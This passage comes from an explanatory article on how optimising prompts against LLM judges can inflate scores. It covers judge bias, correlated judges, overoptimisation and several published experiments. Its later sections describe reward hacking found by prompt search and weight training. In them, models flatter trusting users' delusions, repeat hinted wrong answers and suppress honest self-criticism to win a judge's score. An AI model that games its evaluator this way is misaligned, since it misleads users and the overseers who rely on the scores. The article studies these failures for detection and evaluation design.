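In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration, but noise still left individual estimates typically off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

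### Bias on fresh questions

Suppose an instruction in the prompt makes answers longer, and the judge adds 0.05 for length alone. The prompt keeps this advantage however many new questions the developer uses, because the task model still writes longer answers and the judge still rewards their length.

Testing on more questions can make choosing the worse prompt more likely. Suppose the instruction also lowers answer quality by 0.02, so the prompt containing it scores 0.03 higher than the original on average. With 50 answers per prompt and the same noise as before, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the worse prompt scores higher about 73% of the time. With 500 answers per prompt, this rises to about 97%.

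A held-out question set therefore detects fitting to the questions, but not fitting to the judge. If the score falls on new questions, the search had benefited from luck or from details of the old ones. If the score holds up, the prompt may have improved the answers or may have found a bias in the judge that applies across questions. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that having a new judge score the old questions can reveal a shortcut that worked only on the first judge, but can miss fitting to the questions.

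The same problem arises outside AI. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who uses a straight line to predict an outcome from the size of a treatment. The line predicts well on held-out data, but its prediction is highest for the largest possible treatment, where the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data does not help, because the held-out cases cover the same range of treatments as the original ones. The error matters only when someone uses the line to choose a treatment.

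### Errors that can change the winner

Some biases do not affect which prompt wins. A bias that shifts every score by the same amount leaves the order of the prompts unchanged, and a bias that depends only on the question, such as harshness towards one programming language, cancels out when both prompts are tested on the same questions.

A bias matters when it varies with something the search can change, such as length, tone or the confidence of a diagnosis. Let *w* be the prompt with the highest expected score and *b* the prompt with the highest quality. Because *w* scores at least as high as *b*:

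quality(*w*) + bias(*w*) ≥ quality(*b*) + bias(*b*)

Rearranging gives:

quality(*b*) − quality(*w*) ≤ bias(*w*) − bias(*b*)

The quality lost by choosing *w* can't exceed the difference in bias between the two prompts. If the judge has the same bias for every prompt, that difference is zero and the search loses nothing. If the biases of all the prompts the search can reach lie within 0.05 of each other, it loses at most 0.05. A judge with a small average bias can still lead to a large loss of quality if one reachable prompt has a large bias.

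A constant offset does matter if the loop has a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the score is always 0.1 too high, OpenAI's tutorial loop would stop when the true quality was only 0.7. Arbuzov likewise distinguishes ranking candidates, which an equal shift in every score doesn't affect, from admitting all those above a fixed threshold.

### The judge–truth gap

If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, its bias comes from accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives how these errors affect the overall score. The *false-negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, so the judge accepts:

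accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy, the share of answers that are actually correct, leaves the *judge–truth gap*:

judge–truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 25% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. The gap between the reported pass rate and accuracy is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the judge reports 64% and seems well calibrated. A new prompt then makes the answers more convincing without making more of them correct. If the judge now accepts 75% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the correct ones, the gap is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27. The reported pass rate rises from 64% to 87% while accuracy stays at 60%.

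A small gap between the judge's pass rate and the human raters' doesn't show that the judge makes few errors, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. The gap can also be negative. In Chae and colleagues' study of fire-safety answers, the judge's pass rate was 9.9 points lower than the human raters', because most of its errors were wrong rejections.

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and wrong rejections can only reduce the gap. The judge can therefore overstate the task model's accuracy by at most 5 points when the model is right 95% of the time, but by up to 80 points when it is right 20% of the time. This makes the risk greatest on difficult questions, where developers often have no quick way to check answers. In Zhou's training experiments, in which models learned from their own verdicts, the gap came close to this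 limit when accuracy was low.

This limits how much the score can exaggerate accuracy, but not how far the search can lower accuracy. The limit rises when accuracy falls, so a prompt that lowers accuracy from 60% to 40% raises the limit from 40 to 60 points.

### Judges with the same blind spot

Combining several judges works well if their errors are independent. If three judges each independently accept half of all wrong answers, only 12.5% of wrong answers will pass all three.

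But judges may accept the same wrong answers because each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished. Each judge accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the polished ones, and within each group the judges' verdicts are independent. A search then finds a prompt that makes every wrong answer polished.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Wrong answers accepted before the search | After the search |
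|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 50% | 90% |
| At least two of three accept | 50% | 97% |
| All three accept | 36% | 73% |

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer still helps, but far less than it would if the judges were independent, and it also rejects more correct answers. After the search, a majority vote does worse than a single judge because it reinforces the verdict each judge is already likely to give.

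Zhou proves a general version of this result. If there is a type of wrong answer that every judge is almost certain to accept, the panel is almost certain to accept it too. The proof assumes that no judge becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as a shared plausibility signal rises. It also assumes that the judges' verdicts are independent among answers with the same plausibility, an assumption that favours the panel. The rule for combining verdicts must accept when every judge accepts, and an extra acceptance must never turn an overall pass into a fail. Majority voting and unanimity both meet these conditions.

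The result holds only if all three judges share the blind spot. If one of them reliably detects that adjusting the garbage collector cannot fix the memory problem, a panel that must agree unanimously to accept an answer will reject answer B, however polished it is. A program that tests the fix wouldn't share the blind spot either, because its verdict doesn't depend on how plausible the answer looks.

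A judge can also commit to its own solution before using the answer it has to check. Zhou shows that if the judge reaches its solution independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. This method is easy to apply to a numerical answer but harder to apply to an explanation of a memory leak, because two correct explanations may use different words and recommend different fixes.

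Averaging numerical scores has a similar limit. If the errors of *k* judges have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has as much error as the average of *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. Arbuzov calculates that averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges, but reduces chance error, if independent between judges, to 0.29 of one judge's.

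Measuring how much bias the judges share requires answers whose correctness is already known, because a shared error looks like agreement when the judges are compared only with one another. Arbuzov's correlations are illustrative rather than measured, so they show how the limit works but not how severe it is for any real panel.

### What prompts, selection and training can reach

A biased judge does little damage if the task model never produces the answers the judge overrates. Wahi compares three ways of raising a score by the behaviour each can produce. In *best-of-n* selection, the task model writes *n* answers to a question and the judge picks one. Prompt search changes the instructions given with every question, and weight training changes the model itself.

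| Method | What it can reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* selection | Answers that the model already writes under its current prompt | The number of answers per question |
| Prompt search | Behaviour that some instruction can produce in the unchanged model | The prompts that the search tries |
| Weight training | Potentially also behaviour that no tested instruction reliably produces | Training data, computing power and any penalty for changing the model |

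Suppose the judge overrates answers that end by claiming the fix has been tested, and the task model adds such a claim to one answer in 1,000. With best-of-4 selection, only 0.4% of questions would have a candidate answer that includes the claim. One line in the prompt could put it in nearly every answer. Training the model's weights could have the same effect without leaving an instruction for a developer to find.

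The methods can also reinforce each other. If a new prompt puts the false claim in 20% of answers, at least one of four answers will contain it on 59% of questions, so best-of-4 selection can put the claim in most of the selected answers.

Researchers often measure how far a method has changed a model's behaviour with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old probability, then averages this over answers drawn from the new distribution. A divergence of 0 means that nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* selection, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that:

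divergence ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

The limit is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues give a simple counterexample to earlier papers that treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, picking the best of *n* can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, even as the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is nearly exact when *n* is small enough that the same answer is unlikely to appear twice, as with most long technical answers.

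Capping a prompt's length doesn't limit the divergence in the same way. Suppose the original prompt produces the one-word reply "Done" once in a billion answers, and a new prompt reads "Reply only with Done". If the model obeys, the divergence is log 1,000,000,000, or about 20.7. The best-of-*n* formula gives that value when *n* is about 2.7 billion. A much longer addition might change the answers very little. A cap on length or edits makes a prompt easier to review, but a developer has to examine the answers to find out how much the new prompt changed them.

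Even a measured divergence only loosely limits how much the judge's average error can change. If the judge's largest and smallest errors differ by *M*, the average error can change by at most *M* × √(divergence ÷ 2). With *M* = 0.2, best-of-4 selection can add at most about 0.11 to the average error. If the errors could range from −1 to 1, the limit would be 1.13, which is useless because scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1.

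Moving further from the original behaviour doesn't always mean more exploitation. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, of which the judge overrates only the second. Making the second answer slightly more common exploits the judge at a divergence of only 0.013, while making the first much more common doesn't exploit it, even at a divergence of 0.280.

If training can produce everything that a set of prompts can, its worst possible result is at least as bad as the worst from those prompts. But that doesn't show which method will find a bad result first. A language model may immediately propose a prompt that uses a shortcut, while training may need many examples to find the same shortcut.

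### Why quality can rise and then fall

The best-known picture of overoptimisation is a curve in which the score keeps rising while true quality improves, peaks and then declines. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically. Thousands of human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores by best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed this formula, where *d* is the square root of the divergence:

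gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

The α term represents the initial gain, and the β term represents the loss that grows as optimisation continues. The gold score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection for a similar effect, so divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

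Independent, normally distributed noise would not produce this decline. If true quality is also normally distributed, each extra point of score raises expected quality by the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. With equal variances, that is half a point. Expected quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls as the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward models were trained on, where high scores no longer indicate quality.

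A small example from Wahi shows how this can happen. A model has five possible answers, and the judge ranks the three most common ones correctly. It gives its highest scores to the two rarest, which are poor. Applying best-of-*n* selection to his figures gives:

| Answers per question | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
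| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight answers, the judge mostly avoids the worst common answer and picks the best one. With 1,000, the rarest answer almost always appears, and the judge picks it. Without selection, the two rare answers together make up only 4% of the model's output.

Wahi then keeps the same five answers but changes the judge so that it overrates the most common one, which is worthless. Quality now falls as soon as selection begins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that under best-of-*n* selection, quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. The judge's imperfection alone doesn't determine which pattern occurs. Quality still improves steadily if the judge adds a constant to every score, and a search may stop before quality peaks.

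Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, quality changes direction at most once as *n* increases. One of these assumptions, that no two answers get the same score, often fails for LLM judges. The result also doesn't cover prompt search, because a new prompt can change the answers in ways that don't follow the judge's existing ranking, so quality could fall under one accepted prompt, recover under the next and fall again.

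The rise and fall still appears in recent work with language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it with several reward models when selecting answers to school mathematics problems. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. When the amount of data limits the gain, optimising harder brings no further gain and may cause harm. Extra data helps only slowly, since doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

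These figures apply to reward models trained on comparisons, and a developer who writes a rubric for an existing language model has no equivalent number to put into the formula.

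## Experiments that optimise prompts against a judge

Some experiments with the four-step loop check the winning prompt on tasks with known answers. Others use a second judge to check its answers, which is weaker evidence because two judges can make the same mistake.

### How a search uses the score

The common optimisers differ mainly in what the model that writes new prompts learns about the old ones.

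*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. APE gives a language model example inputs and outputs, and the model proposes instructions that might produce those outputs from those inputs. APE then scores the candidates, keeps the best and can search for variations on them. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

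OPRO, which *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced, also gives the model the scores of earlier prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) prints an example from school mathematics, where the goal is to find a good opening phrase for the answer. "The solution to this involves" scored 37 and "Let's solve the problem" scored 72. The model generates the next phrase from such a list. If a judge rewarded length, prompts that ask for long answers would have high scores in the list, and the model could continue the pattern without any information about its cause.

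ProTeGi, described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), adds written criticism. A language model looks at failed answers and describes what is wrong with the prompt. It then edits the prompt to address each criticism and paraphrases the edited versions to produce more candidates. The program scores the candidates and carries the best few into the next round, and the number it carries is the *beam width*. After the last round, it returns the prompt with the highest score. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) compared a variant of ProTeGi with the original, using six rounds, a beam width of four and batches of 64 examples.

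*GEPA* (2025) keeps a more varied pool of prompts. A strong language model reads a batch of the task model's attempts, with their scores, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same batch, the program tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. The program picks the next prompt to revise at random from those with the top score on at least one validation question, favouring prompts that lead on more questions. A prompt that handles memory faults unusually well can therefore still be chosen for revision with a mediocre average, but at the end the program returns the prompt with the highest average. *GEPA* reports gains of more than 10% over the leading earlier optimiser, and much faster learning than a reinforcement-learning run that used 24,000 attempts.

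*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that most prompt optimisers, including APE, OPRO and ProTeGi, score prompts against labelled answers. Success with labels shows that a search can raise a score, but not what happens to the answers when a judge gives the score.

### One round of ProTeGi

Suppose the developer starts with the prompt "Name the most likely cause and the fix, briefly". On the memory question, the task model writes answer A. The judge gives it a 6 and comments that it is plausible but thin, with no structure and no way to confirm the fix.

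The optimiser's language model reads A, the comment and some other low-scoring answers. It writes this criticism: "The prompt asks for brevity, so answers leave out verification steps and lack structure." From this it produces two edits and a paraphrase. The program then scores each prompt on a larger set of questions. The last column shows how many of the recommended fixes would work, a number the search has no access to.

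| Task prompt | Average judge score | Fixes that work |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 70% |
| Original, plus "then explain how to check that the fix worked" | 6.9 | 74% |
| "Write a comprehensive report with headings, a numbered plan and a checklist" | 7.8 | 61% |
| Paraphrase of the report prompt | 7.6 | 61% |

With a beam width of two, the program keeps the report prompt and its paraphrase and drops the only edit that improved the answers. A beam width of four would keep all of them for another round, but the program would still return the highest-scoring prompt at the end.

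The criticism was partly right, because A lacked a way to confirm the fix. Written feedback can lead a search to a real improvement much faster than a list of scores can. It can also describe the judge's biases, so the search doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

ProTeGi will also miss answer B's wrong diagnosis in the next round, because it draws its criticisms from answers that scored badly and the judge gives B a 9. The optimiser's model will therefore receive no criticism that would lead it to write an instruction to prevent the error.

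### Swiss law exams and two judges

Elganayni and colleagues used ProTeGi to optimise prompts for four task models on LEXam, the benchmark of Swiss law exams. They ran it with a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) and a stricter one (DeepSeek-V3). They used 60 questions to generate criticism, 240 to choose between prompts and 2,541 for the final test.

ProTeGi's original tasks had right and wrong answers, but the exam judges give scores between 0 and 1, so the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it scored lower than the answer produced with LEXam's own prompt for the same question. Each search ran for six rounds with a beam width of one, and each task model wrote the criticisms and edits for its own prompt. The researchers then scored each winning prompt with both judges. The table shows the gains over LEXam's prompt, in points out of 100.

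| Task model | Optimised for Qwen, scored by Qwen | Optimised for Qwen, scored by DeepSeek | Optimised for DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Optimised for DeepSeek, scored by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

All 16 gains are positive. They range from 2.8 to 6.7 points when the same judge guided the search and scored the result. The averages have standard errors of about half a point, and the search didn't use the test questions, so luck with the questions can't explain most of the gains. The smallest gain, 1.00 point, is a little under two standard errors if the two averages are independent. These errors don't include variation between searches. The researchers used one random seed for all their searches, so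 the table doesn't show how different the prompt from a second search would have been.

Prompts transferred better from Qwen to DeepSeek than from DeepSeek to Qwen. Prompts optimised for DeepSeek gained 4.2 points on average with DeepSeek as the judge and 3.1 with Qwen, so they kept about three-quarters of their gain. Prompts optimised for Qwen gained 5.7 points with Qwen and 6.7 with DeepSeek. For three of the four task models, the prompt optimised for Qwen scored higher with DeepSeek than the prompt optimised for DeepSeek did, so the searches guided by DeepSeek evidently missed prompts that DeepSeek would have scored higher.

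Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to a difference in leniency between the judges. DeepSeek's feedback penalised answers for including things they should not have, which led to narrow prompts full of prohibitions. Qwen's feedback concentrated on omissions and led to flexible, general outlines. The researchers conclude that developers should optimise with a lenient judge. The prompts fit their explanation, but the two judges also come from different companies and differ in size and training, so two judges are too few to show that leniency made the difference.

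Qwen3-235B's gain of 12.06 points is the most striking figure in the table. With LEXam's prompt, DeepSeek scored this model's answers 6.4 points lower than Qwen did, but with the prompt optimised for Qwen, the gap was only 1.1 points. The scores are consistent with DeepSeek having penalised a real fault in the original answers that the new prompt corrected, but also with DeepSeek overrating some feature of the new answers.

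The researchers also optimised for LEXam's official score, the lowest of three judges' grades, with Qwen3-32B as the task model. The official score rose by only 0.79 points. The resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with Qwen as the only judge and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek. Elganayni and colleagues blame conflicting feedback from the judges, which penalised opposite faults.

Whether this weak result is good or bad depends on whether the larger gains with single judges reflected better answers. If they did, the combined score prevented the search from finding those improvements. If the prompts only raised those judges' scores without improving the answers, the combined score was useful because it resisted such gains.

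### What a second judge can settle

A held-out judge, one that plays no part in the optimisation, can expose a shortcut that works only on the first judge, but not a bias that both share. Suppose a new prompt gains 6 points with the judge that guided the search and 4 with a held-out judge. At least three explanations would produce those numbers:

| What happened | Change in quality | Bias that both judges share | Bias of the first judge only | Gain with first judge | Gain with held-out judge |
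|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers improved | +4 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| Only their surface changed | 0 | +4 | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| Answers got worse | −3 | +7 | +2 | +6 | +4 |

Scores from the held-out judge show that about 2 points of the gain were specific to the first judge, but they don't show how much of the other 4 came from better answers and how much from bias that both judges share. The 2-point estimate also depends on the held-out judge having no relevant bias of its own and using the scale in the same way. These assumptions can fail, because the gains were larger with DeepSeek than with Qwen, and subtraction would then give the first judge a negative bias.

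If the gain disappears with the held-out judge, the developer has good reason to suspect that the search exploited the first one. But the gain could also disappear because the held-out judge can't recognise correct diagnoses, even if the prompt produced more of them.

### Whether the legal answers improved

Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains. They found that the original answers were notably weak, while the new ones were more detailed and legally plausible. The new answers restated the facts, identified the relevant provisions and worked through them the way law schools in the German tradition teach. In one case, the original prompt's restrictive wording had kept the model from the correct answer. The researchers conclude that the higher scores came from more methodical legal reasoning rather than changes in formatting.

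The review makes it likely that some of the improvement is real, particularly in the case with the restrictive wording. But ten questions are only 0.4% of the test set, and choosing those with the largest gains favours cases where the original answer was unusually bad. Suppose a new prompt raises scores by 70 points on one question in ten and lowers them by 2 points on the rest. The average gain is 5.2 points, but a review of the ten largest gains would show only large improvements. A review of the ten largest losses, or of a random sample, would have been more informative.

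All ten of the improved answers were also longer than the originals. The judges sometimes remarked on the verbosity but did not deduct marks for it. The extra length could be a sign of quality, a cause of undeserved credit, or both. "Legally plausible" is also a weak standard, since the Polish exam drafts convinced readers until someone checked the citations. The researchers report no blind grading by legal experts, so their paper shows that the scores rose and transferred, but not how much the legal content of the answers improved.

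The optimised prompts are some of the best evidence in the paper because anyone can read them. The prompt for gpt-oss-20b, optimised with Qwen as the judge, tells the model to write in German. LEXam's original prompt told it to answer in the language of the question, and some of the questions are in English. Average scores still rose in both languages. If the model obeyed the new prompt, it answered English questions in German, and neither judge's average score showed this.

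Two prompts optimised for DeepSeek contain obvious mistakes. One tells the model to clarify overlaps between a statute and "Zwerg", which is German for dwarf. The other cites Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code for defamation, although that article covers false accusation. Both prompts still scored higher than LEXam's original prompt with both judges. The mistakes may have done little harm, since they concern very few questions. The search kept them because it evaluates each prompt only by its average score.

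### A judge-guided search on questions with known answers

Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that optimising for a judge can improve correctness. Their Prompt Duel Optimizer needs no labelled answers. The judge sees two answers to the same question, written under different prompts, and picks the better one. Fifty prompts would make 1,225 pairs, so the program concentrates on promising prompts whose results are still uncertain. It ranks prompts by how many others each one beats more than half the time. Periodically, it drops the weakest prompts and replaces them with variations on the strongest.

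The researchers tested the optimiser on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts and judging the answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. On logic puzzles about who is lying, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 76.6% without an optimised prompt to 94.2%. On puzzles about tracking seven objects, it rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. The optimiser had the highest accuracy of the methods that used no labels on 13 of the 16 tasks. On two tasks, accuracy was 2.8 and 1.7 percentage points lower than without an optimised prompt, which could be due to variation between runs.

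The results depended on whether the judge could recognise a correct answer. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama preferred the correct one 85% of the time on the lying puzzles and 89% on the tracking puzzles, but only 59% on a task about geometric shapes, which is not much better than guessing. The prompt the judge selected for the shapes task was 59.8% accurate, while selecting from the same pool by labelled accuracy gave one that was 71.2% accurate.

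Wu and colleagues then replaced the judge with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which preferred the correct answer on the geometry task 87% of the time. With this judge, the search found better prompts using the same number of comparisons. A stronger judge is therefore a sensible remedy when a weak one lacks the knowledge to recognise correct answers.

A judge is harder to exploit on multiple-choice questions than on an engineer's question. If one answer is "yes" and the other "no", the judge can focus on which is right. When both prompts led to the same answer, the judge compared the reasoning instead. The researchers found these verdicts less reliable, and giving them less weight often helped the search. A long technical answer is more like the second case, because the judge must weigh the diagnosis together with its explanation, layout and level of detail.

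### Other model families and a small human study

Wu and colleagues had no simple measure of accuracy for open-ended questions from web searches, so they had Llama score the final answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers. Llama had also guided the search for prompts. To check whether its scores favoured prompts that had been optimised against them, the researchers had judges from other model families score the same saved answers. They compared ten prompts from their optimiser with ten from SPO, a simpler method that also relies on a judge.

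| Judge | Prompt Duel Optimizer | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (guided the search) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The Prompt Duel Optimizer came out ahead with every judge, so its advantage is not just Llama's bias towards its own choices. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest judge, the difference was half as large as with Llama. Keeping the answers fixed was a good choice because only the judge changed. However, both sets of prompts came from searches that used a judge. If both searches exploited the same bias, much of its effect would cancel out in the difference.

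The researchers also ran a small study with people. They selected 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two optimisers' answers differently. Ten graduate students not involved in the research saw each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer with the higher Llama score.

This supports Llama's verdicts on ordinary factual questions. However, the students were not specialists, and they compared answers from two optimised prompts, not answers from before and after optimisation. They also used the same criteria as the judge, including clarity and completeness, so they could share its bias towards answers that look complete.

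In none of these experiments did experts grade answers from before and after optimisation without knowing which were which. For long technical answers, that would be the most direct evidence of whether a higher score meant a better answer. The closest substitutes are the researchers' own review of the ten legal answers and the students' comparison of two optimisers.

### A panel that never grades an answer

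In *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether several scorers choose better prompts than one. Their method, GMPO, uses three models, each of which calculates how improbable the correct worked solution is, given a prompt and a question. The paper calls these models judges, although they don't read and score answers as LLM judges do. GMPO averages the three results, after adjusting for differences in scale, and keeps the prompt that makes the correct solutions most probable.

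A prompt can't raise this kind of score by making a wrong answer look convincing, because the method never scores the task model's answers. However, the developer needs correct solutions for the training questions, and a prompt that raises the probability that the panel assigns to a solution may not help the task model find it.

On mathematics and reasoning tasks with known answers, Zhao and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 84.22% when they selected prompts using scores from three judges, and 83.61% using scores from one. Choosing among the candidate prompts at random gave 81.33%, so most of the improvement was achieved with a single judge.

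They also tested the prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the benchmark reports raw and length-controlled win rates. The table shows results for the task model, Qwen2.5-14B, without optimisation, with GMPO, and with PMPO, an earlier optimiser that also scores prompts by the probability of target text.

| Prompt | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length (unoptimised = 100) |
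|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 32.13% | 36.93% | 100 |
| PMPO | 51.49% | 42.57% | 130 |
| GMPO | 48.58% | 45.56% | 121 |

PMPO raised the raw win rate by 19.4 points but the length-controlled rate by only 5.6. GMPO raised them by 16.5 and 8.6 points, so a developer who looked only at raw wins would have chosen PMPO's prompt, which had the smaller length-controlled gain. The length-controlled gains aren't necessarily the true ones, because length control can take away credit that longer answers deserve. Still, a conclusion about prompt optimisation can depend heavily on whether length is controlled for, and Elganayni and colleagues did not control for it in their legal scores.

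### Searches against scores with known flaws

In most experiments, researchers can't tell whether a search has found a shortcut, because they don't know what the judge's weaknesses are. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, avoided this problem by using three tasks with scores they knew a model could exploit:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewards the hinted answer. On the other half, it rewards the correct one.
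- **Selective flattery.** Users ask whether a delusional belief is true. If notes on a user's past conversations show uncritical trust in AI, an LLM judge rewards agreement. For sceptical users, it rewards a sensible reply.
- **Word chains.** The model links two words through a series of set phrases and lists reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole reply and scores the links, so a model that honestly criticises its own work risks a lower score.

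The word-chain task is the closest to judging technical answers because its flaw comes from an ordinary design, in which the judge reads the model's comments on its own answer. The engineer's task model could exploit the same flaw by adding a claim that its fix had been tested.

The researchers used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 proposing the changes. In some runs, but not the ordinary ones, they told the proposing model to look for shortcuts.

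Ordinary search usually found the shortcut in the hinted questions, and instructions to look for it made little difference. In each of the other two tasks, only one of nine ordinary runs produced a prompt that used the shortcut in more than 60% of the cases where it could. So a prompt search won't necessarily find a judge's weakness. The models that proposed prompts also seemed reluctant to recommend obvious cheating, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to safety training. That reluctance would protect less against a bias towards headings or length, because asking for headings or a longer answer doesn't look like cheating.

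For comparison, the researchers trained the weights of the same task model on the same scores. Training generally reached higher scores than prompt search, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched it, but training needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the task model. On the flattery task, every version of the trained model that they examined agreed with at least 20% of the trusting users' delusions. Prompt search found these shortcuts less reliably, but it needed so many fewer calls that it can be run many times.

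### Reading and editing the winning prompt

A developer can read an optimised prompt, but not trained weights. Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 check whether each prompt described the shortcut the model was using. For the trained models, which had no such prompt, it checked their written reasoning instead. Among models that exploited the score often, the prompts were much more revealing than the written reasoning. Some told the model outright to repeat an earlier answer even if it was wrong.

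Reading the prompts did not reveal every shortcut. In the one ordinary word-chain run that exploited the score heavily, the check recognised the shortcut in only 32% of the cases where the model used it, compared with 93% for runs where the model was told to look for shortcuts and 1% for trained models. A shortcut is easier to recognise in a prompt written by a model that was told to look for one than in a prompt that produces the same behaviour without stating it.

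The researchers next had Gemini 3 Pro delete the instructions that caused the cheating. They did this only for runs with instructions to look for shortcuts, so the prompts may have been easier to clean than usual. When Gemini received a description of the shortcut, the edited prompts led to less cheating and better results on a separate measure of quality, but lower scores from the original judge.

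For the hinted questions and the flattery task, Gemini did about as well with only a general definition of cheating. The word chains were harder:

| Word-chain prompts | Replies without honest self-criticism | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After optimisation | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Edited with a description of the shortcut | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Edited with only a general definition | 43.4% | 0.412 |

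When given only the general definition, Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". Its input did not include the users' requests, which asked for criticism, so the instruction looked harmless. Reviewers of an optimised prompt need to know what users will ask for as well as what the prompt says.

Traces of a shortcut can also remain in a prompt after it is edited. One prompt described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader to notice such oddities.

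A word-chain prompt in the paper's appendix shows how a reader can remove one shortcut and miss another. The prompt advises linking words through "the", "of" or "to", and describes ordinary word pairs such as "The car" as acceptable and high-scoring. These links break the task's rules, which require set phrases whose meaning goes beyond their individual words. Gemini was told only about the missing self-criticism, and it left this advice in place. The separate measure of quality might not expose the problem, because half of it comes from the same judge's verdicts on the links.

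The report prompt in the memory example would be even harder to catch, because "Write a comprehensive report with headings, a numbered plan and a checklist" reads like good advice. The developer would have to try the fixes to discover that the prompt lowers the share that work.

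## Experiments that train models on judge scores

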